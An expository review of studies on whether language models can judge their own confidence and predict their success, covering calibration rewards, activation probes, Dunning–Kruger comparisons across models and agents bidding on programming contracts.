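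Even so, stated confidence carries information. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* reports the metacognitive efficiency of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-option tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Every efficiency ratio was above 0.5 but below 1, the value for an ideal observer.

### Predicting another model's successes

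A confidence signal can be accurate without any self-knowledge. If a student says she will probably fail a question on medieval Hungarian tax law, a stranger could predict the same, because nearly everyone would fail it. Kadavath and colleagues recognised that their models might have learned which questions are hard in general, so they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

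Xiao and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own success. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. When the models saw only the questions, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well, and the test had little chance of revealing self-knowledge. However, they found similar results with other models, and with models that hadn't been trained to make these predictions.

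When the models had the answers as well as the questions, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen also scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, with 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%. This fits Kruger and Dunning's view that judging an answer takes knowledge of the subject, whoever gave the answer. Predicting success from the question alone apparently depends less on that knowledge, since Qwen had no advantage without the answers.

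Xiao and colleagues then trained one general predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. It also did slightly better on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's record. The general predictor had more examples to learn from, which may explain part of its advantage, but much of what it learned was not specific to any one model.

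### Questions on which models disagree

Similarities between models can hide a model's self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that on about 80% of factual questions, any two of them were either both right or both wrong. If a probe correctly predicts from Gemma's activations whether Gemma will be right, the same prediction will therefore usually hold for Llama. To remove this overlap, the researchers trained their probes on all the questions but compared them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

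Among these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success on the factual ones better than another model's activations did, for all three models and all three sets. A model's own activations had no advantage on maths problems, and on one set another model's activations usually predicted better. This difference makes sense because the obscure facts a model learns depend on its training text, whereas a maths problem with many steps is likely to be hard for any model.

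The advantage on factual questions was small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model to the comparison, the average gain in AUROC never exceeded about 0.03. The published figures also imply that probes using a model's own activations had AUROCs below 0.6 on these questions, not far above chance. Part of the gain may arise because the other model's activations mislead the probe. They reflect what that model knows, and it was right where the first model was wrong, and vice versa. But this would still mean that activations carry information specific to each model.

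### Predicting behaviour

The evidence for privileged access is stronger when models predict their own behaviour than when they predict their own correctness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanation of its own answer with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour.

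Few models predict their own behaviour well without special training. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that most models' predictions of their own behaviour fit another model's behaviour almost as well as their own. After training, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict that behaviour could.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) concludes from studies like these that a model has an advantage in predicting itself because it has access to the concepts it has learned. But this doesn't show that it observes its own processing. Similarly, a woman can predict that she would choose tea over coffee by imagining the choice, without observing how her mind makes it.

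Researchers have tested introspection more directly by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asking the model whether it notices anything. Liu and colleagues report that models can sometimes identify the concept, but that the ability is fragile. Even reliable introspection would not be enough to detect errors, because a model might correctly report that it was about to name Sydney as the capital of Australia while nothing in its activations indicated that the answer was wrong.

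### How a model produces its stated confidence

In people, confidence may come directly from the evidence that produced the answer or from a partly separate evaluation, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. Kumaran and colleagues looked for the same distinction in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it trivia questions with its own earlier answers, each followed by a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break after the answer cannot depend on the later request. If Gemma worked out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should have little effect on its rating.

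Changing the activations at the line break had a large effect on Gemma's stated confidence. Adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers raised it, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. The researchers also replaced the activations there with those from another question. When the replacements came from a low-confidence answer, Gemma stated lower confidence in an answer it had previously rated highly, although the question and answer stayed the same.

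The researchers also stopped Gemma from drawing directly on the question and answer when it stated its confidence. This changed its ratings no more than a control condition did, which suggests that Gemma had assessed its answer as soon as the answer was complete and retrieved that assessment when asked.

The assessment contained more information than the word probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where Gemma selects its first word, did not affect its stated confidence. This is good evidence that the evaluation is partly separate from the process that produces the answer.

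Evaluating an answer separately does not necessarily produce a better confidence estimate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's words. As with other kinds of self-checking, the same misconception can affect both the answer and the confidence in it.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

People use their confidence to decide what to do, such as leaving a question blank if they are unsure and a wrong answer would lose marks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this too. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they repeated the questions with an option not to answer, it declined 56.6% of them. The probabilities it had given its answers in the first round were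 a much better predictor of which questions it declined than the questions' difficulty or wording.

The researchers also changed this behaviour directly by adding high- or low-confidence patterns to Gemma's activations. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

Declining questions helped GPT-4o only modestly. It declined more than half of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. It was also more cautious than instructed. When it was told to answer whenever it was more than 46% sure, it still declined about half the time at 80% confidence.

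Stated confidence helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the answers' probabilities, but it predicted which answers were right less well than those probabilities did. The researchers also found no sign that Gemma's decisions drew on any information about its correctness beyond these two kinds of confidence. A signal can therefore influence a model's behaviour without being accurate, just as a person's feeling of doubt can influence theirs.

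### What further training does to calibration

Training a model can test the dual-burden account. If a model judges itself badly only because it lacks skill, its self-assessment should not improve much unless it gets better at the task.

After a model learns to imitate text, companies usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce answers that earn high ratings. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were badly calibrated after such training. They largely corrected this by adjusting a single setting, called temperature. A model computes a score for each option, and the researchers divided every score by 2.5 before the scores were converted into probabilities. For a question with two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86%, 95% to 76%, and 60% to 54%.

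With two options, the adjustment leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so their AUROC does not change. Choosing the right number requires a record of past successes but no knowledge of the subject. The same value, 2.5, worked on three different sets of questions, so the further training seems to have made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar result from Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 models. The models had almost the same d′ and meta-d′ before and after further training, although metacognitive efficiency fell slightly, mainly on science questions.

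### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Companies also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, often with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model gains nothing by admitting doubt under this system, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues therefore had their model state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and subtracted a penalty when it didn't match the result:

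reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. With a stated confidence of 100%, the model scores 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.2. With a stated confidence of 60%, it scores 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36.

A model earns the most on average, p², by stating the true probability, p, that its answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some other penalties would bring this problem back. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

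The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with two later versions, one trained on each of the two rewards. All three had to state their confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0 is perfect. The new tasks are six sets of questions on trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for right answers | Also rewarded for calibration |
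|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Trained task: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Trained task: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| New tasks: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| New tasks: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| New tasks: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model much better at the task, but the model's stated confidence became useless for finding mistakes. This goes against the idea that people or models will see their errors once they become more competent. Training with the calibration reward greatly improved self-assessment while accuracy stayed about the same, so lack of skill cannot have been the only reason the model assessed itself poorly.

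Most of the improvement from the calibration reward could have come from lowering every estimate. Judging from the figures, the model trained on the ordinary reward said it was nearly 100% sure of almost everything. The calibration reward reduced the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that said "62%" every time would have scored about 0.24, achieving most of that reduction without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

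The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is more interesting, because a model cannot achieve it by lowering every estimate. It requires information about which answers are likely to be wrong, and some of this was already available in the model trained on the ordinary reward. That model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, but the probabilities of its answers' words had an AUROC of 0.72. The calibration reward may have trained the model to use this existing information when stating its confidence.

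*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answered "lignite" when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous, but said no when asked whether it knew the answer. After training to make the two kinds of response consistent, it answered both questions correctly.

The task in Damani and colleagues' experiment also made some failures easy to predict. Each question originally came with two relevant paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. A model can detect that a necessary fact is missing without being able to answer the question, just as a doctor may know that she needs a blood test before she can make a diagnosis. When an error comes from a false belief, there is no such gap to detect.

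Prompting alone did not give the same benefit. When Damani and colleagues prompted the version trained on the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The version trained for calibration had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

Researchers have had less success training people to monitor themselves better while their skill stays fixed, as Rouy and colleagues found when they repeated Carpenter's experiment. The comparison with the model is loose, however, because people in that experiment already had some idea of which of their judgements were right, while the model started with almost none.

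### Whether the improvement carries over to new subjects

The calibration-trained model discriminated almost as well on the new tasks (AUROC 0.68) as on the task it was trained on, so it probably had not learned only to notice missing paragraphs. But its calibration error on the new tasks was 0.21, seven times as large as on the trained task.

Xiao and colleagues found the same split when they tested their general predictor, trained on MMLU, on trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.90, the same as that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia predictor. After they adjusted its probabilities using 5% of the trivia data, the error fell to 0.031.

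Doubtful answers may show similar signs in many subjects, but the share of them that are wrong depends on how hard the subject is. A model or a person can use what they learned in one subject to spot doubtful answers in another, then adjust their confidence based on a short track record in the new subject.

Discrimination does not always carry over to new tasks so well. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model was poor at predicting whether it would get the last word of a passage right, until they trained it on that task too. When Damani and colleagues trained their model on maths instead, its AUROC was 0.67 on maths but 0.60 on other subjects.

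First showing the model 500 written examples of how to reason about uncertainty improved these figures to 0.78 and 0.66. This version had become better at recognising its mistakes in other subjects, but it made more of them, getting only 43.8% of the questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on the ordinary reward.

A model can also give high confidence to contradictory answers after calibration training. Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on the paragraph questions to answer the same question several times, then added up its confidence in the different answers. Only one answer could be right, so the total should have been no more than 100%. It was usually close to 100% on the task the model had practised, but often higher on new tasks.

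## Whether weaker models overestimate themselves more

Several studies report a Dunning–Kruger effect in language models because weaker models overestimated their success by more than stronger ones did. This can happen even when no model has any insight into its own performance. Suppose five models each state 85% confidence in every answer they give:

| | Success rate | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC |
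|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 85% | +45 points | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 55% | 85% | +30 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 70% | 85% | +15 | 0.50 |
| Model 4 | 80% | 85% | +5 | 0.50 |
| Model 5 | 90% | 85% | −5 | 0.50 |

The weakest model is the most overconfident and the strongest is slightly underconfident, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. But all five models follow the same rule, and constant confidence produces the whole pattern, as in the noise-plus-bias account with a slope of zero. The gaps between confidence and accuracy therefore don't show that the weakest model is worse at monitoring itself. They still matter to users, because "85%" from the weakest model deserves much less trust than "85%" from the strongest.

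A real deficit in self-assessment would show up in other ways. The weak model might be more confident than the strong one on the same questions, which could not happen if both models always reported the same confidence. Or its confidence might separate its right answers from its wrong ones less well than its knowledge allows, which would lower its metacognitive efficiency. A lower AUROC alone would not be enough to show a deficit, because the model might just know less.

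Luck in test scores is a less serious problem here than in the human studies, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions.

### Similar confidence, different success rates

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found something close to the imaginary case in real models. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to appear in any training text and tested five models on them. Overconfidence ranged from about 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to about 60 for the older GPT-3.5. The models' stated confidence was very similar despite large differences in their accuracy.

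People who answered a sample of these questions estimated their own accuracy much better. They got 66% right, about the same as GPT-4o, and thought they had got 70% right. For nearly 35% of their answers, they put their chance of being right at 50:50.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that the more advanced models have a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect. This seems to contradict their first result because they use the term here for how steeply accuracy falls as confidence falls. When GPT-4o or o1 stated 10 points less confidence, its accuracy was about 25 points lower, compared with about 5 points for people. As confidence fell, the models therefore became more overconfident, while people became less overconfident.

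When accuracy falls steeply as confidence drops, small differences in confidence carry a lot of information, so a steep fall is a strange sign of poor insight. Carla gave 90% to all her right answers and 80% to all her wrong ones, so her accuracy falls from 100% to zero over 10 points. By this measure she would have an extreme Dunning–Kruger effect, although her discrimination is perfect. The advanced models seem to keep their confidence within a narrow range near the top of the scale, and someone with a record of their results could rescale it. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) gives the same result the opposite label, an "inverted" Dunning–Kruger pattern.

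*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also cites work by Wen and colleagues, who found that smaller models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. This pattern could also appear if every model gave the same confidence rating regardless of the task. If both models give a rating of 85% on tasks that the larger one gets right 95% of the time and the smaller one 70% of the time, only the smaller one is overconfident.

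### Code models in 37 programming languages

Researchers have looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect in language models since at least 2023, when *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* compared it with cases in which models gave right answers with little confidence. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident than GPT-4o. Models were also more overconfident about rare languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, than about Python. We would expect both results if confidence varied less than accuracy.

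The correlations the researchers offer as further evidence don't measure overconfidence. The researchers recorded two kinds of confidence. For absolute confidence, a model gave each answer a number between 0 and 1. For relative confidence, it compared questions in pairs and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers then converted these choices into ratings for the questions, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

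Such ratings can rank the questions for one model, but they can't show how many it expects to get right. Whenever one question wins, another loses, so a model that expects to fail every question can produce the same ratings as one that expects to pass them all. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so they look like probabilities, but they still only compare the questions with each other.

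In the main tables, overestimation is absolute confidence minus relative confidence, regardless of how many answers were right. This supposed overestimation tends to increase with performance (r = 0.64), the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger effect. The researchers acknowledge the reversal and conclude that absolute confidence is unreliable, yet they use the same correlations to measure the strength of the effect.

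The tables also give identical figures for the comparison between languages and the comparison between models, including a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. Six models can be ranked in only 720 ways, so no ranking of them could be that improbable. The figure is consistent with a comparison of 37 languages, so the row for models was probably copied from the row for languages. The charts are therefore better evidence than the tables. The researchers don't rule out that the effect is purely statistical.

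### Predictions before terminal tasks

In the newest of these comparisons, *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to read a description of each task and estimate their chance of success before starting. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer terminal to do jobs such as repairing software or setting up a server. They then compared the estimates with the results of up to 32 attempts at each task.

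The models tested were GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and two small models of equal size, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. Each prediction in the table is the sum of the model's published success rate and overconfidence.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 744 billion | 9 billion | 9 billion |
| Easier benchmark: success | 73% | 55% | 42% |
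| Easier benchmark: prediction | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Easier benchmark: overconfidence | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Harder benchmark: success | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Harder benchmark: prediction | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Harder benchmark: overconfidence | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

The weakest model was the most overconfident on both benchmarks. But on the easier one, most of the pattern would appear even if the models had all made the same prediction. If all three had predicted 81%, the average of their predictions, they would have been overconfident by 8, 26 and 39 points, not far from the actual 13, 22 and 38. On one task in the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

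All three models predicted less success on the second benchmark, which was harder. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by 20 points and its predictions by 17, compared with 23 and 21 for Tmax-9B and 11 and 9 for GLM-5.2. The small models' predictions therefore adjusted well for harder tasks but adjusted little for the models being weaker than GLM-5.2. The small models may have been estimating how hard a task would be for a typical model, which would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that models predicted their own success no better than another model could.

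The predictions also seem to have been little help in identifying which tasks would go well. The average squared difference between prediction and result was 0.21 for GLM-5.2, the strongest model, on the easier benchmark, and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. If each model had always predicted its own average success rate, the figures would have been lower, at 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and about 0.25 for the others.

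Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise successful work, much as Kruger and Dunning had students grade other people's tests. Each model scored the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, and the researchers took the attempt it scored highest. On the easier benchmark, a random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55% and Qwen3.5-9B's 54%.

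As in the grammar study, the best performer was the best judge. But the comparison between the two small models fits the dual-burden account less well. Further training raised Tmax-9B's success rate 13 points above Qwen3.5-9B's, but improved its ability to choose a successful attempt by only about one point. It became less overconfident on the easier benchmark mainly because it succeeded more often, while its predictions barely changed. A model can evidently become more competent at these tasks without getting much better at judging them. However, the models judged only from written logs and might have done better if they could have run their own tests.

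### Allowing for how much a model knows

The M-ratio can show whether weak models judge their own answers less well than their knowledge allows, but only on two-option tasks. The most suitable data come from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, which reports ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral on three such tasks.

One task was to notice whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice as high as the other two models', but its efficiency was not clearly higher. McIntosh and colleagues similarly found that people's efficiency did not rise with skill.

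AUROC closely followed d′ in this study (the rank correlation was 0.9). DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, but Mistral was the better monitor once the researchers allowed for task performance. These were three large models, so the comparison provides little evidence about weak ones.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli tested four small models on trivia and measured their confidence by the probabilities they gave the words in their answers. Early versions of the paper used the M-ratio and then another measure, and one reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. The current version withdraws this result, partly because the marking program missed correct answers inside longer sentences, rejecting 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.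 After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third most.

The table gives the corrected results. Information is the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| | Accuracy on trivia | Information, trivia | Information, second set of questions |
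|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before further training | 48% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, after further training | 58% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

On trivia, the more accurate models still tended to have less informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But with only four models, a third of all possible orderings give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. On the second set of questions, the correlation was zero. The measure also ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, so it may have corrected for little in practice. The data do show that confidence can be twice as informative in one small model as in another, and that accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

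Researchers can also study weakness by degrading a single model. Companies often compress models by storing their parameters less precisely, which saves memory and usually lowers accuracy slightly. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to a compressed and an uncompressed version of Llama-3-8B. Judging by the M-ratio, compression changed the model's self-monitoring in different directions for different subjects. The ratio fell from 1.54 to 0.61 for arts questions and rose from 0.80 to 1.21 for geography.

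These changes probably come from the measure. The questions were open-ended, so Cacioli's later objection to the M-ratio applies to this study. The values of d′ were also low, and dividing by a small number makes any ratio unstable. The AUROCs were much steadier. The four subjects kept the same order in both versions, with arts highest and science lowest, and the average was 0.66 in the compressed version and 0.67 in the full one. This kind of compression therefore seems to do little harm to self-monitoring, although a mild loss of precision is a weak test of what happens when a model becomes less competent.

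### Withdrawing answers

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 20 larger models by having them choose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Each model's score was the percentage of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the percentage of its right answers that it withdrew. The table shows the scores of three model families on the part of the test meant to measure calibration.

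| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| Gemma | 18 | 18 | 17 |

Self-monitoring seems to improve with size in one family, get worse in another and stay flat in the third. But this part had only 90 questions, and each model answered them once. If a model got 20 of them wrong, withdrawing one more of those answers would have raised its score by 5 points, which is about the difference between one GPT-5.4 model and the next size up. The largest Qwen model was also specialized for programming, so it differed from the others in more than size.

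The score depends heavily on how readily a model withdraws answers. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers and scored close to zero. They may have been unable to identify their wrong answers, or they may have been able to identify them fairly well but kept them anyway. A confidence rating on a scale would have helped distinguish these possibilities. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even in parts of the test where all its scored answers were right.

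The rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring had a correlation of 0.16, which suggests that they were nearly unrelated, though Cacioli also describes them as largely inverted. Cacioli supported that description with the earlier result on small models, which the corrected paper no longer claims.

### Weak subjects and the failure to act on them

A model can also be weak in one subject and strong in another. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on 5,000 questions in eight areas, including arithmetic, logic, and spatial and social reasoning.

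Wang's main measure of overconfidence, the "MIRROR gap", is the difference between a model's accuracy when it must bet points on its answer and its accuracy when it answers freely. Both are success rates and neither includes the model's confidence, so the gap doesn't measure overconfidence. Wang reports that the gap stayed the same as Llama 3.1 models grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but this doesn't show whether the larger ones were better calibrated. In the main results, the three sizes also had almost the same accuracy when answering freely (39%, 41% and 39%), so there was no clear difference in competence to study.

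Other parts of the study are more useful. When a task combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%. Combining subjects added more calibration error for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (0.59 and 0.58) than for those with 70 and 405 billion (0.43 and 0.49). But it added the most, 0.76, for Mixtral-8x22B, which is much bigger than either of the small Llama models. Wang also set tasks that depended on a subject without making this obvious. The models' behaviour on these tasks, such as how much they bet, had little relation to how good they were at the subject, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.18.

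In the last experiment, models could attempt part of a task themselves, use a tool or ask for help. Wang counted how often they attempted something in one of their weak subjects and got it wrong:

| Condition | Attempted and wrong |
|---|---|
| No information about past scores | 60% |
| The model saw its own scores in each subject | 61% |
| It also received instructions to act on them | 51% |
| An outside program enforced the decision | 14% |

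Showing the models their scores made no difference, just as many chess players remain too optimistic despite knowing their ratings. Explicit instructions helped somewhat. The large improvement in the last row is less surprising than it looks, because the program reassigned tasks in the models' weak subjects, so the models no longer had the chance to fail them. About 39% of these transfers were unnecessary, since the model would have succeeded. If whoever received the tasks got half of them right, the overall success rate would rise from 37% to 48%.

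Stronger models were not reliably more cautious. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 16 models when answering freely, but it attempted and failed 94% of the parts in its weak subjects, compared with 59% for the smallest Llama model.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and action. Most models were right more often when they were more confident, but none consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low. Models can act on uncertainty in some settings, though. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, GPT-5 required stronger evidence before giving an answer that the instructions described as risky. It did so on all three tasks, and the other two models usually did the same. Models may neglect their confidence when they have to work out the consequences of a mistake themselves, rather than being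 told them in the instructions.

### Mistakes a model makes every time

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) reports the best candidate for a real deficit in self-assessment. The researchers trained ten models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, predictions read from their activations correlated with accuracy at 0.73, even on topics left out of the training.

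On most of these new topics, however, the models had mainly learned to predict how consistently they would give the same answer. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own success correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its chances on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted a success rate below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, although it scored lower than that on many questions.

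Yax and colleagues point out that consistency is a better guide to accuracy in a more competent model. This could produce a real difference between strong and weak models. Suppose, for example, that two models each answer 100 questions, giving steady answers to 60 and wavering on 40. Each states 90% confidence when steady and 40% when wavering.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right when steady | 54 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
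| Right when wavering | 16 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Success rate | 70% | 52% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 18 points |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The weak model is more overconfident and worse at identifying its mistakes, although both models use the same rule. This is close to what Kruger and Dunning proposed, but the problem comes from false rather than missing information, as it does with people's confident misconceptions.

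Whether weaker models have this problem more often depends on how many of their mistakes are steady. GPT-3.5 may be an example. Its overconfidence of 60 points means that it got no more than about 40% of Sun and colleagues' yes-or-no questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so something must have drawn it towards the wrong answers. But stronger models make steady mistakes too. In Cacioli's battery, 17 of the 20 models got all six of the hardest trick questions wrong, and they kept and bet on every one of those answers.

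Models can learn to recognise some of these mistakes. On arithmetic, where the new questions were much like the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (r = 0.99). The ability to predict accuracy rather than consistency appeared later in training and did not transfer to distant topics. A model apparently needs a record of its results in a subject before it can identify which of its consistent answers may be wrong.

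None of these studies shows that a lack of skill makes a model worse at using the information it has. A better test would compare a weak and a strong model on two-option questions, with the difficulty adjusted so that both got 75% right and gave equally consistent answers. If the weak model was still more overconfident, or had lower metacognitive efficiency, neither a shared constant nor a difference in information could easily explain the result.

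## Whether models can predict success on whole tasks

Someone who gives a job to an AI system needs to know how likely it is to do the whole job correctly, ideally before it starts. The system is often an agent, a language model that works in many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Confidence in single steps isn't enough to predict success on the whole job, because an agent can take thirty sensible steps and still fail to fix a faulty program.

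### Predictions before 1,140 programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models released between 2024 and late 2025. They showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks and asked it to estimate its chance of solving each one. The instructions told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Each model attempted the tasks separately from making its predictions.

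Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several of them had higher AUROCs than most of the Claude models. Better programming models therefore didn't reliably make better predictions, although the dual-burden account implies that they should.

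The researchers had to switch off the hidden reasoning that some of these models do before they answer. Otherwise a model could have solved the whole task while making its prediction, and its confidence would have been formed after the fact. The results therefore apply to these models in a weaker mode than the one many people use.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, each for one programming task. The model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. For each contract it accepted, it wrote the program, gaining a notional dollar if the program was correct and losing one if it wasn't. The model could see the earlier offers, programs and results, so it could learn from them.

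The researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each of the nine places in a series can hold either kind of task, which makes 2⁹ or 512 possible patterns, and every model worked through one series for each pattern. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit their results.) Half of all the offers were therefore for tasks the model could do, and its expected profit was:

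profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Suppose a model earns $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. If it estimates an 80% chance of success on every contract, its expected profit is 60 cents each, so it accepts them all. It succeeds on half and earns nothing overall. A model with perfect predictions would accept only the contracts it can complete and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

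Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on half of the contracts and a 70% chance on the rest, but can complete only 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its estimates correctly rank the two groups, but it still accepts every contract because even a 70% chance makes a contract seem profitable. If it lowered every estimate by 30 points, it would decline the second group and make money.

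| | Accepted, out of 100 | Completed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% every time | 100 | 50 | $0 |
| Says 90% or 70% | 100 | 50 | $0 |
| Says 60% or 40% | 50 | 35 | $20 |
| Perfect judge | 50 | 50 | $50 |

Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from October 2024. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many as before and still earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make much more money, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. Even at the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

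Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to accepting fewer contracts, since AUROCs rose only slightly. But a model that declined contracts at random would still earn nothing on average. The successful models' predictions must already have had some accuracy about which tasks were too hard for them, and the models began to profit from that accuracy once they stopped accepting nearly every contract.

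The experiment made learning easier in two ways. It left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, so a model could tell the contracts apart from a general sense of difficulty, without knowing its own particular strengths. The instructions also explained that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. Several models still changed little, and this help makes their failure to learn more striking.

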